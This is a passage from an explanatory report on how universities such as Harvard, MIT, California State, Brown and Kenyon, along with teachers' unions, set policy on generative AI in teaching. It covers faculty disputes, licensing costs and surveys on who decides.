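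Dartmouth (2026) recommends telling students how little cheating their peers report, in the hope of easing this pressure. More than 25 years ago, colleges began trying the same approach with alcohol by publicising that most students drank moderately, and some public health officials credit it with reducing heavy drinking. The approach works only if the reassuring figure is true. If 8 per cent of students really copy and paste AI text, telling the other 92 per cent that they are normal could help a good deal. If the real figure is closer to 50 per cent, students will know from their own classes that the college is wrong, and honest students will have less reason to trust it.

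## How the dispute has played out in institutions

Teachers write most of the rules about AI in their own courses, but they rarely decide which chatbot their university buys, how many teaching assistants it hires to run oral exams or what a dean tells new students. Educators argue over these decisions with the people who run their institutions, and sometimes with their own unions.

### Harvard in 2026

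Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which teaches the undergraduates, issued its first guidelines on AI in class in 2023. In spring 2026, Harvard College added a compulsory AI module to its first-year writing course, and over the summer it introduced a chatbot to advise new students on their course schedules, Harvard Magazine reported. The university's teaching centre published ideas for adapting assignments, and the Office of Undergraduate Education required instructors to post an AI policy on each course's website, but neither office told them what the policy should be.

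Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) made its new AI tools optional, so a professor who objects to AI can choose not to apply. According to *Expanded Access to Generative AI Tools at FAS* (2026), faculty, undergraduates, doctoral students and staff were all eligible, but even existing users had to submit a request form by June 15 to keep their access. Harvard University Information Technology offers two tiers of licence for Claude, and schools and units approve each request.

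Lepore complained that Harvard offered large Claude budgets while research funding was under threat and the university was laying off staff. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard College Shutters Dudley Community, Lays Off Writing Center Director* reports that the college eliminated 36 positions and restructured more than 20 others. Jane Rosenzweig, the longtime director of the college's Writing Center, was among those who lost their jobs. The cuts were part of a faculty-wide restructuring and do not show that Harvard replaced writing tutors with chatbots, though the timing could give that impression.

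On September 2, Deming, the dean of Harvard College, sent students the letter that suggested accepting or encouraging AI in long papers. In it, the college promised advisory guidelines by the end of the academic year, after consulting faculty, staff and students, and Deming called the suggestions "thoughts, not statements of policy". Humanities faculty objected at once. The education blogger Joanne Jacobs, summarising The Harvard Crimson's report in *Let students use AI to write their papers, says Harvard dean*, says the historian Peter Gordon wrote that AI in writing classes would worsen a "marked decline in student attention". Only 27 per cent of arts and humanities courses and 35 per cent of social science courses allowed some use of AI, so Deming was suggesting that AI be accepted or encouraged in fields where most instructors had not permitted it.

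Deming referred students to a blog post by Kyle Saunders, a political scientist at Colorado State University. According to Urundul and Binyamin (2026), in *This Year I Believe We Must Act*, Saunders argues that students who are allowed to use AI still fear that teachers will look down on their work, so teachers should openly encourage it and require full disclosure. This would help students who hide AI use because they expect a penalty, but not a professor who thinks the course teaches students to write a draft unaided.

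Anastasia Berg, the philosopher who had attacked Deming's position in The Chronicle, told Urundul and Binyamin that supervised writing takes class time from lectures, discussion and students' questions, and that students lose "hundreds to thousands of hours" of reading, writing and thinking outside class. Deming and Berg agree that unsupervised essays no longer show what a student can do. Deming would test students in other ways, while Berg is more concerned about the learning students lose without the essays.

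Deming sounded more cautious at a student meeting on September 27, saying "I'm not encouraging AI use. I'm not discouraging it either," according to The Harvard Crimson. This is hard to reconcile with the letter, which favoured "actively encouraging AI usage where it can deepen learning". Deming expected a faculty committee to draft the guidelines and did not expect the full faculty to legislate. Lepore had already predicted that nobody would meaningfully debate the policy.

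Harvard's faculty makes binding rules on other matters. In May it voted to cap A grades at 20 per cent of a class, plus up to four more A's, although nearly 85 per cent of undergraduates who answered a student survey had opposed a cap. Advisory guidelines on AI preserve each professor's freedom to ban or require it. A binding vote would have given professors more power collectively, but it could also have taken that freedom away.

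Harvard's departments differ widely in their rules on AI use in senior theses, the long research papers that many students write in their final year. In *Harvard Departments Split on AI Use in Senior Theses*, a Harvard Crimson review, Connolly and Rose (2026) found that 18 of the 50 concentrations (Harvard's term for majors) had a department-wide restriction. Six of them banned AI at every stage, and ten allowed it for research or data analysis but not for writing. Another 17 left the decision to students and their advisers, and 14 were still working on a policy.

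### MIT's committee

In January 2026 MIT's provost, chancellor and chair of the faculty asked a committee to assess how people at MIT were using AI, identify innovations in teaching and assessment, and propose a policy. Its 18 members were 12 professors, four students, and the heads of the libraries and the teaching centre. One of them, the anthropologist Graham Jones, had told The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, that "practically everyone" in the humanities, arts and social sciences at MIT would have to take a stance on AI. All MIT students must take eight classes in those subjects, though most major in technical ones.

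In August, an MIT committee reported meeting both instructors who enthusiastically explored AI and instructors who practised "AI refusal", and found a widespread wish to share experiences and techniques (MIT, 2026). It also reported that fewer students were coming to office hours or joining online discussions and, anecdotally, that in-person study groups were disappearing. The committee attributes these changes largely to AI. That is plausible, because students who can ask a chatbot for help at any hour have less need of a study group, but the committee also notes that campus life had not fully recovered from the pandemic. Comparing attendance before and after 2022 across courses where AI is more and less useful would help separate the two causes.

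The committee wants MIT to offer departments and instructors a menu of policies rather than set one rule for the whole university, reasoning that a poetry seminar, a course on mathematical proof and an architecture studio need different rules. The four sample policies in its report prohibit AI, allow limited use, allow unrestricted use or require it. The committee also wants instructors to explain their choice. For example, an instructor who bans AI from a programming course would tell students that they need to practise debugging for the exam and later courses, not just that using AI is cheating.

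The committee also wants instructors to take students' reluctance to use AI seriously and, where the subject allows, to offer them a way to complete the course with very little AI. It suggests that MIT might develop "AI Light" and "AI Heavy" versions of some courses. This would accommodate both enthusiasts and refusers, though a small department may not have enough staff to teach both versions.

The committee warns against relying on in-class exams because that would reduce students' incentive to work through long problem sets and narrow what an MIT degree shows about its holder. It prefers oral exams, portfolios of work from the whole semester, and take-home assignments followed by a conversation. It also advises against relying on AI detectors, whose output MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept as sufficient evidence. It strongly recommends that instructors tell students when they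 use AI for grading or course materials, since students who are barred from using AI resent instructors' use of it as a double standard.

MIT's committee and Harvard's faculty disagree about limiting the number of A grades. The committee opposes limits, arguing that scarcer A's would give students more reason to take shortcuts with AI. It also discussed whether abolishing grades would remove much of the incentive to cheat. Deming defends Harvard's cap and argues that employers and graduate schools want universities to distinguish better between students. The committee's objection is strongest for homework, because students cannot easily use a chatbot on supervised work. Harvard's cap takes effect in autumn 2027 and must be reviewed by the end of its third year.

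In *AI and education* (Kornbluth, 2026), a letter to the campus that accompanied the report's release on August 25, MIT's president promised guidance, training and pilot funding. On the same day, MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026) invited teachers to sessions on writing course policies and announced further forums for the autumn. The most expensive recommendations will be harder to carry out. Oral exams and regular in-person work in every subject require more teaching assistants and perhaps smaller classes, and Kornbluth's letter committed to neither.

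Critics of AI in education welcomed the report. Lepore called it "remarkably thoughtful" and used it to criticise Harvard, and Jacobs contrasted it with Deming's letter. But the committee also wants AI skills taught from orientation onwards, and it praises a software engineering course in which students can now build nearly production-quality programs within a term. Like Deming, it wants more supervised assessment, oral explanation of written work, less use of detectors and a choice of approaches for instructors. It differs from Deming in not recommending that instructors generally encourage AI use on long papers, and it puts more emphasis on the loss of learning, which it treats as the main danger.

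The friendlier reception at MIT may have come from the committee's caution, from the way MIT involved its faculty and students, or from unrelated circumstances. Harvard was cutting staff and capping grades at the same time, while MIT teaches mostly technical students. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Neither university is typical of American higher education, since faculty at highly selective colleges are more negative about AI than those at open-enrolment ones. Journalists are also more likely to write about a revolt against a dean than about a college where instructors quietly agreed on a policy, so the well-known cases probably make AI seem to cause more conflict than it does.

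### California State's contract

California State University's contract with OpenAI can look cheap or extravagant. It costs $19 a year per potential user and gives every student the same access regardless of income. Critics focus on the total of $39 million over three years. If a lecturer costs $100,000 a year including benefits, the annual $13 million would pay for 130 lecturers. If each taught 200 students a year, they could reach 26,000 students, a small fraction of those the licence covers, but those students would have a human teacher.

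Whether the licence is the better use of the money depends on what it adds, including better data protection, to the free versions of ChatGPT that students can already use. If most students would have managed with a free version, the system has bought much less than a chatbot for everyone, but if many had been paying for subscriptions themselves, it has saved them money and reduced an inequality between students.

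California State's renewal of its ChatGPT licence shows that the system's leaders wanted to keep the service, but it doesn't show whether students learned more with it. Counts of active accounts would not show that either, since a student who has ChatGPT write every assignment is a very active user. Because the licence covered the whole system, there were no campuses without it for comparison. If the university had given the licence to a random half of its campuses a year before the rest, it could have compared the two groups' exam results and course completion before deciding whether to renew.

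A campus licence also complicates teaching for instructors who ban AI, because they have to explain to students why a product the university provides is not allowed in their course. The kind of explanation that MIT's committee recommends would help, but the instructor has to give it, even though someone else bought the licence.

### A union academy with company money

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), one of the two large American teachers' unions, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre in New York City. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million to it. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years, so the companies would pay less than $60 per teacher if it reaches its target.

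The union has a reasonable case for accepting the money. Teachers are already using AI, and many would rather learn about it from their own organisation than from a salesperson. The companies also have a commercial interest in the training, because a teacher who has learned on a company's chatbot is more likely to recommend it to a school. The academy's independence therefore depends on whether its courses cover competitors' products, when not to use AI, and how to do the same tasks without AI, and attendance figures don't measure that.

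The AAUP, the professors' association affiliated with the AFT, published its own critical report on AI in the same month. In AAUP's *New Report Calls for Faculty Control in AI Decisions*, Britt Paris, who chaired the committee behind the report, said that technology companies see higher education "as a cash cow to exploit". The AAUP objected to administrations signing "partnerships" without consulting faculty, and the AFT's leaders had just entered a partnership of their own. Unlike provosts, union leaders are elected, so members who dislike the arrangement can vote for leaders who would end it.

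New York City's United Federation of Teachers, the AFT's largest local, helped found the academy, but its president, Michael Mulgrew, wants schools to avoid new AI products until someone has vetted them. The two positions are compatible if the academy trains adults to use AI for planning and to judge it critically while young children do without it. They would conflict if the training led teachers to bring the funders' products into classrooms before anyone had tested them.

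### Who decides

The best-known figure on who makes these decisions comes from the AAUP's July 2025 report, in which 71 per cent of respondents said that administrators overwhelmingly led them. The association emailed 5,000 randomly chosen members in December 2024, and about 500 replied. If only half of the members held this view, the members who did would have to be almost two and a half times as likely to reply as the others to produce this result. That is possible, because members who felt ignored had more reason to answer a survey on technology and working conditions. The AAUP acknowledges that the results may not represent its own members, let alone all academic workers.

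Other figures in the report appear inconsistent. In one place the AAUP writes that 76 per cent of respondents said AI had led to at least somewhat worse job enthusiasm, and 40 per cent said it had led to worse academic freedom. A few pages later, the figures for "worse outcomes" are 38 and 20 per cent. The lower figures may count only stronger answers, but the AAUP does not explain the difference, so neither set is reliable as a simple measure of harm.

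The survey also mixes generative AI with older technology. Only 15 per cent of respondents said they had to use AI, but about 81 per cent had to use educational software such as Canvas, which universities use to run courses. The AAUP points out that this software has predictive features, so faculty may be using AI without realising it. That matters for privacy, but software that predicts which students may fail a course raises different issues from a chatbot that can write their essays.

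One respondent described administrators making what they "thought was only a tech decision" when it had serious effects on teaching. A university's IT office normally chooses its email system without consulting faculty, and may treat a chatbot licence the same way. But the AAUP's 1966 statement on university government gives faculty primary responsibility for curriculum and teaching methods. Because chatbots can do homework, licensing one is also a decision about teaching, which helps to explain the conflict.

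The AAUP wants each campus to elect a committee of faculty, staff and students to oversee educational technology. The committee would assess products before the university buys them, have a real chance to challenge a purchase, and be able to get a contract cancelled if it found the product harmful or unhelpful. This would give them much more power than the consultation that Deming promised at Harvard, because a dean can consult people without following their advice.

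Faculty control would not always please individual faculty. An elected committee with a majority of sceptics could cancel an AI licence that an engineering professor uses in class, just as an administration can now buy one that a historian opposes. The AAUP also asks for a right to opt out of AI, which would protect the historian but would not let the professor keep the licence.

Administrators see a different side of AI from most teachers. *From AI Use to Funding Cuts* (Whitford, 2026) describes a survey of 376 provosts in July and August 2026, in which about seven in ten used AI at work at least once a week. Seventy-one per cent used it to summarise documents and reports, and 65 per cent to draft messages to staff, faculty or students. AI does these tasks well, and they aren't meant to teach the person doing them. Provosts who rely on their own experience could easily underestimate the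 objections of instructors who grade chatbot essays.

Only one in ten of these provosts said their institution had a centralised AI strategy. The AAUP's members may still be right that administrators lead AI adoption, since an administration can sign contracts without an overall plan. In that case faculty would have nothing to comment on until after each purchase.

### Consultation and its limits

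Part of the dispute is about how institutions make decisions. The University of California Faculty Association accepts judicious use of AI but does not trust senior administrators to manage it, and Lepore criticised Harvard's process as well as its ideas. A professor with this complaint might accept a chatbot licence that colleagues had debated and approved.

No amount of consultation, even through an elected campus committee, would resolve other objections. Gordon thinks AI harms students' attention whoever introduces it. In their *Statement on AI Use* (2026), the English faculty at Kenyon College in Ohio object that companies trained models on most of the members' own writing without consent or compensation.

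The AAUP could have tested how much exclusion matters by checking whether members who said administrators led the decisions were more negative about AI than other members, but it published only overall percentages. A university could test this more directly by showing all its faculty the same draft policy, telling a random half that a dean wrote it and the other half that an elected committee did, and comparing their approval. A large gap would mean that much of the resistance was to the decision-makers.

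No institution covered in this section has shown that it reduced conflict, partly because none has published a measure of conflict before and after a change. The most encouraging account is from Harvard's Extension School, which teaches mostly online and so cannot easily move to supervised exams. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Extension School Instructors Navigate AI in the Classroom Amid Decentralized Policies* (2026) reports that the school sets a basic policy and lets instructors replace it with their own. Many instructors credited the school with helpful guidance, workshops and forums. Some were gradually allowing AI back, while an introductory biochemistry course banned it from all graded work. Instructors there seem to have had support and freedom, but we cannot tell from reporters' interviews whether they were more content than colleagues elsewhere.

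Brown University consulted extensively. Its provost appointed a committee in March 2025, received a draft report in February 2026, held more conversations with faculty and staff, and published the result in July. Brown's *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) announces a listening tour and optional policy templates for the autumn, followed by a campus-wide discussion of whether to adopt a common baseline for AI use. The process gives sceptics several chances to speak, but the recommendations took 16 months, during which AI systems improved a great deal and instructors had to write their own rules.

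Kenyon's English faculty avoided much of this by setting a policy only for their own department. They ask students not to use machine-generated language in their writing, including text from Grammarly, unless an instructor explicitly permits an AI tool. Colleagues in one subject may find it easier to agree, and students in that major get a consistent rule. MIT's committee likewise considers departments the natural unit for coordinating policies.

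Leaving decisions to departments and instructors can calm disputes among faculty but confuse students, who take courses in several departments at once. A first-year student might have to write English essays without AI, use a chatbot for a design project and declare any AI help in biology. MIT's committee recommends that instructors state their rules in a standard format, so that students can at least compare policies and see the reason for each.
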